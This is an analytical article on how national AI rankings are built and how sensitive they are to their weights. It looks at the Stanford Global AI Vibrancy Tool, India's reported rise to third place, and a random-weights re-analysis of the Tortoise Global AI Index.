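The same calculation gives the nominal weights below. The last column applies to the 2023 scores, for which no country had figures on semiconductor exports.

| Indicator | Pillar | Points within pillar | Nominal weight | Weight in 2023 |
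|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer capacity | Infrastructure | 10 of 37 | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Semiconductor exports | Infrastructure | 10 of 37 | 4.6% | 0% |
| National AI strategy | Policy | 10 of 26 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | Policy | 10 of 26 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Number of supercomputers | Infrastructure | 9 of 37 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Internet speed | Infrastructure | 8 of 37 | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Notable AI models | Research | 9 of 70 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
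| Private investment | Economy | 10 of 63 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Patents granted | Research | 8 of 70 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Gender balance of AI talent | Diversity | 10 of 10 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Foundation models | Research | 3 of 70 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

(Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build applications.)

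Some of these weights are hard to defend as measures of importance. Having a national AI strategy is a yes-or-no item, so a country that publishes its first strategy gains 4.4 points in the final score. Private investment can add at most 3.6 points, and to earn all of them in 2023, a country had to match the 67.2 billion dollars that went into American AI companies that year. If the lowest country's investment was close to zero, a first strategy counts as much as about 81 billion dollars of investment at that rate. The panel probably didn't intend this. The policy pillar has less weight than the economy pillar, but it divides that weight among only three indicators, while the economy pillar has nine that count.

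The strategy item probably has little influence near the top of the ranking, since it cannot separate two countries that both have a strategy. But it can matter a great deal for a country without one, because it is worth nearly half of the roughly 9 points that separate third and tenth place in the 2023 ranking.

### Missing data

Three of the 42 indicators have a weight of zero. They are the balance between academic and industrial models, the share of foundation models with open access, and the share of job postings that ask for AI skills. Each had data for fewer than 40% of the countries in 2023, so Fattorini and colleagues display them but exclude them from the score. That leaves 39 indicators in the score, or 38 in 2023 because data on semiconductor exports are missing for that year.

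Because the tool averages within pillars, removing the 10 points for exports from infrastructure's 37 leaves the other three indicators to share the pillar's full weight. Internet speed then counts for 8/27 of the pillar's 17.1%, or 5.1% of the index, which is more than private investment or patents. The combined weight of the two supercomputer indicators rises from 8.8% to 12.1%. If the team instead spread the lost weight over all the pillars, every other indicator's weight would rise by only about a twentieth.

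The blank may have lowered China's score. The export category covers photosensitive semiconductor devices, which include solar cells, and China exports more of those than any other country. China would probably have scored well on this indicator, but the indicator's weight went to supercomputers and internet speed.

The tool fills other gaps with the median, which can mislead when a blank really means zero. The foundation-model indicators had data for 2 of the 36 countries in 2019 and 2020, 7 in 2021, 8 in 2022 and 15 in 2023, probably because more countries had started to produce such models. But a country with no recorded models is scored as a mid-level producer. When only two countries have data and their figures differ, one scores 100, the other scores 0, and the remaining 34 all score 50. A country could then lose points by releasing its first model. The three foundation-model indicators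 make up only 3.7% of the total, which limits the effect on overall scores.

Missing data also complicates comparisons over time. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), which announced the 2024 edition, described the United States as "quickly pulling away" from China. According to Fattorini and colleagues, China led in 2017, the United States overtook it in 2018 and its lead has since grown. For 2017, however, 16 of the 42 indicators had no data for any country, including everything in the responsible AI and public opinion pillars. The change of leader in 2018 is fairly reliable, because the set of indicators hardly changed that year. The later growth in the US lead is less reliable, because part of it may come from indicators added to the index. The responsible AI pillar, which counts conference papers, entered in 2019, and by 2023 the United States was submitting more of those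 papers than any other country.

### How much weight would put China first

For 2023 the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17, a lead of 29.89 points. But China published the most AI papers, both in journals and at conferences, and granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. Because China leads on these indicators, some set of weights must put it first overall.

The robustness measure of Foster and colleagues gives the amount of weight that would have to move. Suppose a critic takes the same fraction *r* from every indicator and gives all of it to patents. China would have the highest patent score, 100. With a third as many patents, and with the lowest country close to zero, the United States would score about 33, so it trails by 66.7 points. The two countries draw level when the remaining lead equals the new deficit:

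29.89 × (1 − r) = 66.7 × r

r = 29.89 / (29.89 + 66.7) = 31%

Patents would then count for a third of the index, ten times what they count for now. Users cannot raise patents' present share much with the sliders unless they also lower other indicators. Moving patents from 8 points to the maximum of 10 raises their weight only from 3.3% to 4.0%.

The result does not depend much on the exact number of patents. If the United States had none, it would trail by 100 points and the result would be 23%. No deficit on this scale can exceed 100 points, so the result cannot be lower than 23% for any indicator or combination of indicators.

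A more targeted reweighting takes weight only from indicators on which the United States is strong. American companies received $67.2 billion in private investment, compared with $7.8 billion for Chinese companies, and the United States produced 61 notable models to China's 15. On a min-max scale starting near zero, China scores about 12 on investment and 25 on models. Deleting both indicators and giving their weight to patents would cut the American lead from 29.9 to about 19 points.

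These well-known figures account for little of the lead. Investment adds 3.2 points and notable models 2.8, while patents subtract 2.2. The other 26 points come from 35 indicators that receive much less attention. The lead is therefore hard to overturn by disputing any one of them, but a problem affecting many of them at once would matter more than a dispute about patents.

All these figures assume plain min-max scaling. On a logarithmic scale, the United States would still lead on every indicator where it leads now, but often by less. If the lowest country had 10 million dollars of private investment, taking logarithms would raise China's investment score from 12 to about 76, and the indicator would add less than one point to the American lead. A 30-point lead therefore depends partly on the scale, and it does not mean that China has 57% of American strength in AI.

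### Sub-indices and pillars

The tool also offers three sub-indices, which apply the same default weights to parts of the data. The United States led all three in the 2023 data.

| Sub-index | Pillars used | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Research; infrastructure | United States (79.20) | China (53.08) | India |
| Economic Competitiveness | Economy | United States (59.27) | China (27.09) | Luxembourg (26.25) |
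| Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement | Policy; public opinion | United States (63.14) | United Kingdom (60.21) | Belgium (55.92) |

China trails on all three sub-indices, so no set of weights on them could put it ahead. The American lead also depends little on softer subjects such as public opinion and legislation, which a common objection says inflate the American score. Research, infrastructure and the economy together have 24 of the 35 pillar points, and an index made of these alone would give the United States 72.6 and China 44.4. That 28-point lead is hardly smaller than the one in the full index.

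The economic score combines totals with rates. Luxembourg comes within a point of China because it is among the top three countries on the AI hiring rate, the concentration of AI talent and the net migration of people with AI skills, all of which are rates. A country with fewer than a million people can rank first on these measures without attracting much investment. In the tool's separate per-head view, Luxembourg ranks first overall.

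The policy sub-index has the smallest gap between first and second place, with the United States only 2.9 points ahead of Britain. That lead is fragile because a national strategy and the number of AI laws passed each make up 26% of the sub-index. Counting laws is a crude measure of governance. In a September 2024 version of the paper, Fattorini and colleagues counted 23 American laws and 3 Chinese ones between 2017 and 2023. A government that controls AI through regulators' orders earns nothing on this indicator, however strict the orders are.

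Stanford HAI announced that the United States led in "virtually every pillar", but in the paper, Fattorini and colleagues describe the United Kingdom as leading in education and in policy and governance. Britain had the most AI study programmes in English and the most mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings. The published scores are consistent with this, because if the United States had full marks on responsible AI, its total would imply an average of only about 44 across education and diversity.

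A country that led a pillar in 2023 may not lead it later. Citing the 2026 AI Index, CIW News reported in *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* that China produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States 394, after the United States had been ahead in 2024. The responsible AI pillar consists entirely of such paper counts, taken from six conferences. Under the 2024 weights, a reversal on that scale would lower the United States' score by about 3 points and could raise China's by up to 6, depending on how many China had before.

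### Indicators that may undercount China

Several data sources probably cover China less well than the United States. The main ones together account for about 32% of the 2023 score. If they all err in the same direction, changing the weights would not reveal the error.

| Source | Indicators | Share of 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, the professional network | Hiring, skills, talent concentration, migration, gender balance | 10.5% |
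| Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers | Number of supercomputers, capacity | 12.1% |
| Mainly English-language records of foundation models | Models, datasets, applications | 3.7% |
| Studyportals, a directory of degree courses | English-taught AI programmes, number and share | 5.7% |

LinkedIn's indicators cover 25 of the 36 countries, and China does not seem to be one of them. Fattorini and colleagues had 2023 figures for China on 35 of the 42 indicators. One of the seven missing indicators is semiconductor exports, for which no country had data. They do not name the other six, but the number matches the five LinkedIn indicators plus the job postings indicator from the labour-market firm Lightcast. The number of gaps in every earlier year also fits this explanation, allowing for series that had not begun or covered only two countries.

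If that is right, about a tenth of China's score is the score of the median country. This does not necessarily lower China's score, because its true figure on, for instance, the net migration of AI talent could be below the median. Even where LinkedIn has data, its membership varies from country to country. Talent concentration is the number of AI workers divided by all LinkedIn members, so it may be too high where the site's users are mostly international professionals, and Fattorini and colleagues therefore advise caution with it.

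The Top500 list includes only machines whose operators submit test results, so it misses any that are kept secret. The coverage tables would not show such an omission as a gap, because China would still have a figure, though one that was too low. Correcting it could also lower the American score. If China's real capacity were twice that of the United States, China would rise to 100 on the indicator, the United States would fall from 100 to about 50, and its overall lead would shrink by up to 9.5 points.

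The indicator for AI study programmes covers only those taught in English, so a degree taught in Chinese adds nothing to China's count. The records of foundation models also come mostly from English-language sources. Fattorini and colleagues therefore cut the weight of each of the three indicators to 3 points, which reduces the effect of the undercount but does not correct it.

To close the 30-point gap from these sources alone, China's scores on nearly all of them would have to rise from near zero to the maximum, unless the corrections also lowered the US score. But China's recorded scores are well above zero, because it receives the median score where data are missing and Fattorini and colleagues count infrastructure among its strengths. If its recorded scores averaged 40 and the true ones 80, China would gain about 13 points and still trail by 17. Undercounting could plausibly explain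 a good part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The tool's measure of investment is also incomplete. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that private investment probably understates China's spending on AI, because the Chinese government also invests through its guidance funds. If China had the same private investment score as the United States, its 2023 total would rise by 3.2 points. But the tool has no indicator for data centres either. The same report counts 5,427 of them in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, so adding them to the infrastructure pillar would probably widen the American lead.

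### Two sets of weights from the same team

In September 2024, Fattorini and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper with the same countries, indicators, years and coverage but different weights, so comparing the two versions helps show how weighting affects the results. By November they had lowered the weight of pillars and indicators with poor data. The combined weight of responsible AI, education, diversity and public opinion fell from 36% to 20%, while that of research, the economy and infrastructure rose from 51% to 69%.

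| Country | Score with September weights | Score with November weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.78 (1st) | 70.06 (1st) |
| China | 36.41 (2nd) | 40.17 (2nd) |
| United Kingdom | 31.89 (3rd) | 27.21 (3rd) |
| India | 28.16 (5th) | 25.54 (4th) |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.96 (4th) | 22.72 (5th) |
| France | 27.88 (6th) | 22.54 (6th) |
| South Korea | 24.66 (7th) | 20.48 (7th) |
| Singapore | 23.28 (9th) | 18.15 (10th) |

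The top three countries kept their places between the September and November rankings, but the gaps between them changed a lot. China's lead over the United Kingdom grew from 4.5 points to 13, so the United Kingdom no longer looked like a close rival. India and the United Arab Emirates swapped places. Belgium fell from tenth place out of the top ten, and Japan entered at ninth.

The September weighting also gave an oddly large share to gender balance among AI workers on LinkedIn, which the revision reduced. As the only indicator in the diversity pillar, it received all of the pillar's weight, 5.5% of the total. That made it the heaviest indicator in the index, with two and a half times the weight of private investment.

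Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In the November paper, they accept that the ranking depends heavily on the weights and encourage users to try their own. In Stanford HAI's announcement, Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, called the tool unique among national AI indices in allowing this, but the paper's comparison table lists the Global AI Index as customisable too. The sliders are useful for testing a particular view, but most readers will see only the default ranking, and the sliders do not show which positions stay the same across a range of weights.

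The authors also advise treating ranks below the top two or three as approximate, because small changes in weights can reorder countries with similar scores. The United Arab Emirates leads France by only 0.18 points. If France were 50 points ahead on a single indicator, such as AI laws passed, moving less than half a per cent of the total weight to that indicator would reverse their order. Unusual values in a single year can also shift a country's rank, so the team planned to add three- or five-year averages to smooth them out.

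### The 2025 edition and the promised update

The next edition appeared in November 2025, with data through 2024. AI Spectrum India, a trade news site, reported that the team cut the indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven, merging education, workforce and diversity into a single "talent" pillar. The cut raises the average nominal weight of an indicator to about 4.3%, from 2.6% for the 39 indicators that counted in the 2024 edition.

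The United States scored 78.6 in the new edition and China 36.95, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. Reversing that lead of nearly 42 points would require moving at least 29% of the weight, up from 23% before. The lead is 12 points larger than a year earlier, but some of the increase may be due to changes in the indicators as well as the data.

The update promised for the end of 2026 had not appeared by early December. The tool's page still showed the 2025 edition, so the newest data in the ranking were almost two years old.

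## India's move from seventh to third

In December 2025, Indian newspapers and ministers announced that India had climbed from seventh place to third in Stanford's ranking. *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), a PTI story in Daily Excelsior, dates the seventh place to 2023 and the third to 2024. But a year earlier, Stanford had ranked India fourth for 2023, and the 2025 edition revised that rank to seventh. India therefore rose four places if its 2024 rank is compared with the revised 2023 rank, but only one place if it is compared with the original.

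Stanford has published three ranks for India in 2023. India came fifth under the weights of September 2024, fourth under those of November 2024, and seventh in the 2025 edition. For the same year, the United Kingdom came third in both 2024 versions and sixth in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition ranked the United Kingdom fifth for 2024, which is a rise of one place from that edition's 2023 rank but a fall of two from the 2023 rank in the earlier versions.

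### What changed between the editions

Stanford's page for the 2025 release confirms that the indicators changed, but Fattorini and colleagues leave the details to separate release notes. AI Spectrum India reports a cut from 42 scored indicators to 23 and from eight pillars to seven. PTI also lists seven pillars, including the new one for talent.

The figure of 23 is less certain. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) and Ullah's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete* both list 42 indicators in eight areas, probably repeating the old edition's description. AI Spectrum India misdates India's two ranks by a year. The number 23 is plausible, but it rests on one weak source and needs checking against the release notes. The press reports also omit the new weights and the revised scores for 2023.

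The revised ranks alone show that the scores for a past year changed a lot. Britain and India could drop to sixth and seventh only if at least three countries that had been behind them passed both. South Korea was the third-closest country behind India in the old edition, 5.1 points back, so at least one country must have gained five points or more on India.

The old weights suggest where Britain and India might have lost points. Britain led on two indicators, English-taught AI degree programmes and mentions of AI in parliament. Each had a nominal weight of 2.6%, so together they supplied 5.3 of Britain's 27.2 points. If the new edition dropped them, Britain would have lost those points but gained whatever it scored on the indicators that received their weight.

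India ranked second on both the number of social media posts about AI and its share of such posts worldwide. A country's share is its number of posts divided by the world total, so min-max scaling gives a country the same score on both indicators if they count the same posts. Together they made up 3.5% of the index. A check for duplicates would probably have removed one of them, and India would have lost points if that weight had gone to an indicator on which it scored lower.

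Some of the revision may come from changes in the 2023 figures rather than in the formula. Ullah mentions improved data sources, and databases of papers and patents often add records late.

### How a score can fall while a rank rises

India's published score fell from 25.54 to 21.59 between the editions while its rank rose from fourth to third. India moved up because Britain's score fell much further.

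| Country | Score for 2023 (2024 edition) | Score for 2024 (2025 edition) | Points behind India in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 21.59 (3rd) | – |
| South Korea | 20.48 (7th) | 17.24 (4th) | 4.35 |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 (3rd) | 16.64 (5th) | 4.95 |
| Singapore | 18.15 (10th) | 16.43 (6th) | 5.16 |
| Spain | Outside the top ten | 16.37 (7th) | 5.22 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22.72 (5th) | 16.06 (8th) | 5.53 |
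| Japan | 18.47 (9th) | 16.04 (9th) | 5.55 |
| Canada | Outside the top ten | 15.56 (10th) | 6.03 |

(The 2024 scores from sixth place down come only from Ullah, who also presents the old edition's per-head scores as new, so they are less certain than the others.)

The two columns come from different formulas, so these falls do not mean that all these countries became weaker. India's score may well have risen between 2023 and 2024 under the new formula.

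Even if the formula stays the same, a country's score can fall in the same year that its rank rises, because under min-max scaling a leader's growth lowers every other country's score. Suppose an index weights investment and papers equally, and the lowest country has none of either. The leader then doubles its investment from $100 billion to $200 billion, and nothing else changes.

| Country | Investment (billion dollars) | Papers (thousands) | Score before | Score after |
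|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100, then 200 | 100 | 100 (1st) | 100 (1st) |
| D | 30 | 10 | 20 (2nd) | 12.5 (3rd) |
| E | 12 | 26 | 19 (3rd) | 16 (2nd) |

Country E loses three points but gains a place, although its own performance has not changed. The leader's growth halves the investment scores of both D and E, so it could not have changed their order on investment alone. But it also cuts D's investment lead over E from 18 points to 9, while E's lead on papers stays at 16. This has the same effect on their order as halving the weight of investment.

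This may have helped India. In 2023 it ranked first on citations of AI conference papers and second on AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If American investment grew quickly in 2024, countries whose scores depended more on investment would have lost more than India did.

### Separating revision from real change

An analyst needs to apply both formulas to both years of data to separate the effect of a change in method from the effect of real-world changes. Three of those four results exist for India.

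| | 2023 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of the 2024 edition | 4th | Unknown |
| Formula of the 2025 edition | 7th | 3rd |

Stanford calculated India's seventh place by applying the new formula to the old data. The newspapers that set seventh place beside third were therefore comparing ranks produced by the same formula, and the rise isn't simply a product of the revision. But the four-place rise does depend on the new formula, because India started fourth under the old one and could have risen at most three places.

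The missing result would show whether India rose under the old formula. If the old formula also puts India third on the 2024 data, India rose under both formulas, though by different amounts. If it leaves India fourth, India rose only under the new formula. If it puts India fifth, India fell under the old formula but rose under the new one.

The calculation is simple because Fattorini and colleagues published the old formula and all its weights, but some of the dropped indicators may have no 2024 figures. In that case, an analyst could run both formulas on only the indicators that the two editions share. This would miss any effect of the dropped indicators, which may be what moved India.

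Applying the old formula to the new edition's 2023 figures would show how much of India's drop from fourth to seventh came from revised data. Scoring the 2024 data on the 2023 scale, with the same minimum and maximum for each indicator, would remove the effect of the leader's growth. In the invented example, D and E would keep their scores of 20 and 19, and the leader's score would rise to 150. A score above 100 looks odd in a published ranking but is fine in a test.

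Scores are better to compare than ranks in all these runs, because the gaps between places vary so much. On the 2024 scores, moving from seventh place to fourth takes 0.9 points, while moving from fourth to third takes more than 4.3, so three of the four places India gained may have required only a small increase in its score.

### How secure third place is

India's lead over South Korea is larger than the gap between fourth place and tenth, which is only 1.7 points. Foster and colleagues' robustness measure can be used to estimate how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order. If South Korea were 50 points ahead of India on some indicator, about 8% of the total weight would have to move to that indicator. That is nearly twice the average weight of each of the 23 indicators. With a similar lead on some indicator, Britain would pass South Korea if 1.2% of the total weight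 moved there.

Small changes in the weights are therefore unlikely to move India from third place, but they could reorder the countries behind it. The larger revision of the 2023 ranks moved at least one country by five points relative to India, and a shift of that size against India in the 2024 ranking could push it out of third place.

According to AI Spectrum India, Stanford says countries can move up quickly through targeted policy because their scores are so close. Countries with such close scores can also swap places without any change in policy.

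### What the indicators recorded in India

The clearest change is in hiring. In 2023, AI hiring in India grew 16.8% relative to overall hiring, according to Fattorini and colleagues. A later document from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, cites Stanford for annual growth of about 33%, the highest in the world. If the two figures belong to the same series, the growth rate nearly doubled.

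In a set of 23 indicators, a 50-point gain on one of average weight would add 2.2 points, enough to move a country from tenth place to fourth. But the hiring indicator measures growth, so India's score will drop again once hiring levels off, even at a high level. Republic World (2025) attributed India's rise to the 16.8% figure, but that figure is from 2023, when India ranked seventh.

Other evidence better explains why India scores well than why it rose. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), India was the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub in 2024, with 19.9% of the total, but it had also been second in 2023. The headline of Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025) reported a 252% surge in India's "talent pool", but the figure is the growth in AI workers' share of the workforce between 2016 and 2024, or about 17% a year.

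PTI reports that India improved in research, the economy and talent, but gives no figures. It also reports that India fell five places in the policy and governance pillar, even though its overall rank rose.

Several newspapers mentioned Amazon's plan to invest 35 billion dollars in India by 2030 and Microsoft's commitment of 17.5 billion. Both companies announced their plans in late 2025, too late to affect a ranking that uses 2024 data. Much of the money may not count towards India's private investment score in later editions either. In the 2024 edition, that score covered only money that AI start-ups receive, which would exclude spending by Amazon or Microsoft on their own data centres.

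### How officials and newspapers used the rank

Indian officials had also cited the earlier edition, which ranked India fourth for 2023. Based on that ranking, the government described India in a written answer to Parliament as one of Stanford's top four countries, along with the United States, China and Britain. After the new edition came out, politicians celebrated a climb from seventh place, which was India's 2023 rank in that edition.

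Priyank Kharge, the technology minister of the state of Karnataka, praised India's four-place rise and listed the state's start-up funds. He named policy as one of the subjects the ranking covers, but a news agency's summary carried by Lokmat Times reported progress on policy, the one pillar on which PTI reported a fall.

Descriptions of what Stanford measures also changed. Business Today's *Global AI race* (2025) described India as third in "artificial intelligence competitiveness", and the government's Digital India site later used similar words. Stanford has a separate sub-index for economic competitiveness, and Luxembourg ranked third in it in the 2024 edition.

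At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited the rank in an argument with the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* reports that he was objecting to her remark that India belonged to a second group of AI economies. Firstpost's *India ranks among top global AI powers, says Ashwini Vaishnaw at Davos* (2026) quotes him as saying that Stanford puts India third "for AI preparedness". The IMF's own index measures preparedness, while Stanford's tool measures activity, development and impact, so the two can rank India differently without either being wrong.

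Stanford's work also gives little support for putting India in the first group. In their 2024 paper, Fattorini and colleagues sorted the leading countries into three tiers, with the United States and China at the top and India and Britain in the middle. The 2024 scores fit those tiers, with India 15.4 points behind China and 4.4 ahead of South Korea.

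## The Global AI Index under random weights

India, which ranks third in Stanford's tool, only just reached the top ten of the 2024 Global AI Index, according to ICTT's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language briefing on that edition. Tortoise Media launched the index in December 2019 to measure each country's "capacity" for AI. Outside researchers have probably tested its weights more thoroughly than those of any other ranking of AI strength.

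### Seven dimensions and their weights

The researchers tested the 2023 edition, which combined 111 indicators for 62 countries into seven dimensions and took a weighted sum of the dimension scores.

| Dimension | Pillar | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Innovation | 0.26 |
| Commercial ventures | Investment | 0.24 |
| Talent | Implementation | 0.15 |
| Development | Innovation | 0.14 |
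| Infrastructure | Implementation | 0.11 |
| Operating environment | Implementation | 0.06 |
| Government strategy | Investment | 0.04 |

Raconteur, a British business magazine, describes the index's "development" category as based on patents and the strength of the open-source community, and "operating environment" as covering areas such as legislation and public trust. Research and commercial ventures together make up half of the index, and operating environment and government strategy together make up a tenth.

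In *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (Zicari, 2020), Mousavizadeh, the head of Tortoise's data team, said the team had agreed the weights for the first edition with its experts and given priority to talent, research and money. She conceded that the weights were "subjectively constructed" but said tests had shown their impact to be "relatively insignificant compared to the impact of the actual values themselves". She gave no figures from these tests.

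By 2023, the weights also reflected data quality. As Shivani explains in *Global AI Index in a Glance*, an article for the blog The IP Wave, Tortoise lowered an indicator's weight when few countries had figures for it. The 4% weight for government strategy could therefore mean that Tortoise considered strategies unimportant or that it had little confidence in the data. Stanford's low weights are ambiguous in the same way.

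The sixth edition of the index, which still seems to be the newest, appeared in 2025 under the name of The Observer. Tortoise had taken over the Sunday newspaper from Guardian Media Group that April, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Tortoise plans for The Observer*. The newspaper was to become the company's flagship brand, according to Arab News' *Tortoise Media to relaunch Observer this weekend*. African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* lists the edition's top five as the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* adds that France came sixth, Germany ninth and Switzerland twelfth.

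(African Manager's article also shows how easy it is to misread such an index. It gives Tunisia a total of 7 out of 100, but scores of 44 to 88 on the seven dimensions. A weighted average of those numbers could not be anywhere near 7. They are almost certainly ranks, so research, which the article calls Tunisia's weakest area, is its strongest.)

### Drawing the weights at random

In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested the 2023 edition with stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Like the audit of the Global Innovation Index, SMAA re-ranks the countries under many random draws, but it varies only the weights. Each draw assigns each of the seven dimensions a random weight between 0 and 1 and ranks the 62 countries by weighted sum. SMAA then counts how often each country finished in each position across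 the draws.

The result is a table of probabilities, with a row for each country and a column for each position. In the invented example with countries A, B and C, A leads B by 80.8 points on investment and trails by 72.7 on patents. A therefore comes first whenever the weight on investment is more than 0.9 times the weight on patents, which happens in 55% of random draws. B comes first in the other 45%, and C is always third.

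To get a single ranking from the simulations, Campello and colleagues use the Condorcet method, which compares the countries in pairs and counts each simulation as one vote. A country ranks above another if it was ahead in more than half of the simulations. Pairwise votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the team use a further rule to resolve such cycles.

With a plain weighted sum, the ranking they present as needing no fixed weights is the same one that equal weights would give. Every random draw has an equally likely mirror image in which each weight *w* becomes 1 − *w*. Adding one country's leads over another in the two draws cancels the weights and leaves its lead on the simple sum of the seven scores. If that lead is positive, the country must be ahead in at least one draw of each pair, and therefore in at least half of all draws.

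Random weights are less neutral than they sound. On average they give each dimension one seventh of the total, or 14%, which cuts research from 26% and raises government strategy from 4%. The single ranking shows the effect of dropping Tortoise's priorities altogether. The probabilities also show how far a country's position can move from its equal-weight position.

### Discounting dimensions that overlap

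Campello and colleagues' second objection was that the index's dimensions overlap. Across the 62 countries, research and commercial ventures correlate at 0.86, research and development at 0.85, and development and commercial ventures at 0.83. If two dimensions largely measure the same thing, a weighted sum counts it twice. Research, which has the largest weight, also overlaps strongly with three other dimensions.

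To correct for this, they used the Choquet integral, a way of averaging in which the value of one score can depend on the others. For each pair of dimensions it needs an interaction index, which is negative when the two overlap. All the indices in this case are negative or zero, and the formula then simplifies to

total = weighted sum + ½ × sum over all pairs of (overlap × gap between the two scores)

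where "overlap" is the size of the interaction index.

In an example using only research and commercial ventures, the weights are 0.26 and 0.24 and the overlap is 0.19, the larger of the team's two estimates. One country scores 50 on both, and another scores 80 on research and 20 on commercial ventures. Their weighted sums are almost the same, at 25.0 and 25.6. The Choquet integral leaves the first country's score at 25.0 and raises the second's to 31.4.

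This discounts the lower of a country's two scores. When its commercial score is below its research score, each commercial point is worth 0.14 instead of 0.24, because the research score is assumed to have captured part of it already. As a side effect, countries with uneven scores gain the most, whereas a geometric mean penalises them.

The gain can be large. ICTT lists Russia's seven scores from the 2023 edition, which range from 1.7 for commercial ventures to 91.3 for government strategy. Their weighted sum is 22.7, and even the milder of the two corrections adds 6.5 points. A reader who thinks an AI strategy is worth little without companies or researchers will not see the correction as removing a bias.

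The two corrections turn correlations into overlaps in different ways. One brings each overlap as close as possible to the matching correlation, but it treats pairs unequally. Infrastructure and development get no discount, although they correlate at 0.59. The other makes every overlap the same fraction of its correlation. That fraction is only about 3%, because government strategy's weight of 0.04 is too small to allow a larger one. Campello and colleagues prefer the second correction because it treats pairs more evenly.

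The dimensions may also overlap less than their correlation implies, since two countries may produce most of it. Among the nine highest-ranked countries of the 2024 edition, the research scores and development scores that ICTT lists correlate at 0.93. Without the United States and China, the correlation is −0.44. That figure exaggerates the lack of overlap, because a country that is weak on one dimension can only get into the top nine by being strong on another. But South Korea, with 11 on research and 37 on development, and Britain, with 23 and 12, clearly have different strengths. The OECD's advice against reducing weights because of correlation alone seems sensible here.

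### What happened to the ranking

Campello and colleagues produced eight alternative rankings. Two keep Tortoise's weights, and each adds a different Choquet correction. Three use unrestricted random weights, one with the plain sum and one with each correction. The last three also use random weights but keep Tortoise's order of importance, so research always has the largest weight and government strategy the smallest.

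| Country | Published | Tortoise's weights, milder Choquet correction | Free random weights, plain sum | Random weights in Tortoise's order, plain sum | Range over all nine rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4–7 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5–9 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3–9 |
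| Israel | 7 | 8 | Below 10 | 5 | 5 to below 10 |
| Germany | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5–8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | Below 10 | 6 | 5 to below 10 |
| Finland | 10 | 10 | 8 | Below 10 | 8 to below 10 |

(The paper's text puts Switzerland seventh in the published ranking, but its tables put it ninth.)

The United States and China are first and second in every version. Singapore is third in all but one, where South Korea takes its place. Britain falls from fourth to seventh under free random weights, with or without a Choquet correction, but it stays fourth in all three rankings that keep Tortoise's order of importance. Its fourth place therefore depends much more on giving priority to research and commercial ventures than on the exact size of the weights. Shivani identifies research, talent and the commercial sector as Britain's main strengths in 2023, and these are three of the four most heavily weighted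 dimensions.

South Korea's position varies much more, from third to ninth. It rises under free random weights but falls when the random weights keep Tortoise's order. A likely reason is that South Korea's 2024 scores are far higher for government strategy and infrastructure than for research and commercial ventures.

A very small change in weights can also alter the ranking. Canada and South Korea swapped places when Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, keeping the other five weights fixed. On the 2024 scores, South Korea was 15 points ahead of Canada on infrastructure and 11 behind on operating environment, so this shift would move the gap by 0.26 points in South Korea's favor. If the 2023 scores were similar to those from 2024, Canada had led by about a quarter of a point or less, and no panel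 of experts can set weights precisely enough to settle a gap that small.

### How many pairs changed order

Campello and colleagues compare whole rankings using the Kendall distance, the share of country pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated rankings would be about 0.5 apart, because each pair would be equally likely to be in the same or opposite order.

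The 62 countries form 1,891 pairs. Rankings from free random weights are at a distance of about 0.30 from the published ranking, so they reverse the order of roughly 570 pairs. That is more than halfway to the number expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Keeping Tortoise's order of importance does less than one might expect to bring the simulated rankings closer to the published one. The distance is 0.26 (about 490 reversed pairs) with the plain sum, and 0.20 and 0.31 with the two Choquet corrections. The simulated rankings are, however, closer to each other than under free weights.

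Some of these distances are surprisingly high. With Tortoise's own weights, the ranking under the milder Choquet correction is 0.21 away from the published one, which means about 400 reversed pairs. Yet only two of the 45 pairs among the top ten are reversed, Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany, so almost all the reversals must involve countries further down. Scores are close together there, but 400 is still a lot for a change that hardly affects the top ten. The team have released their code, so someone could check the figure, which does not affect the positions in the table above.

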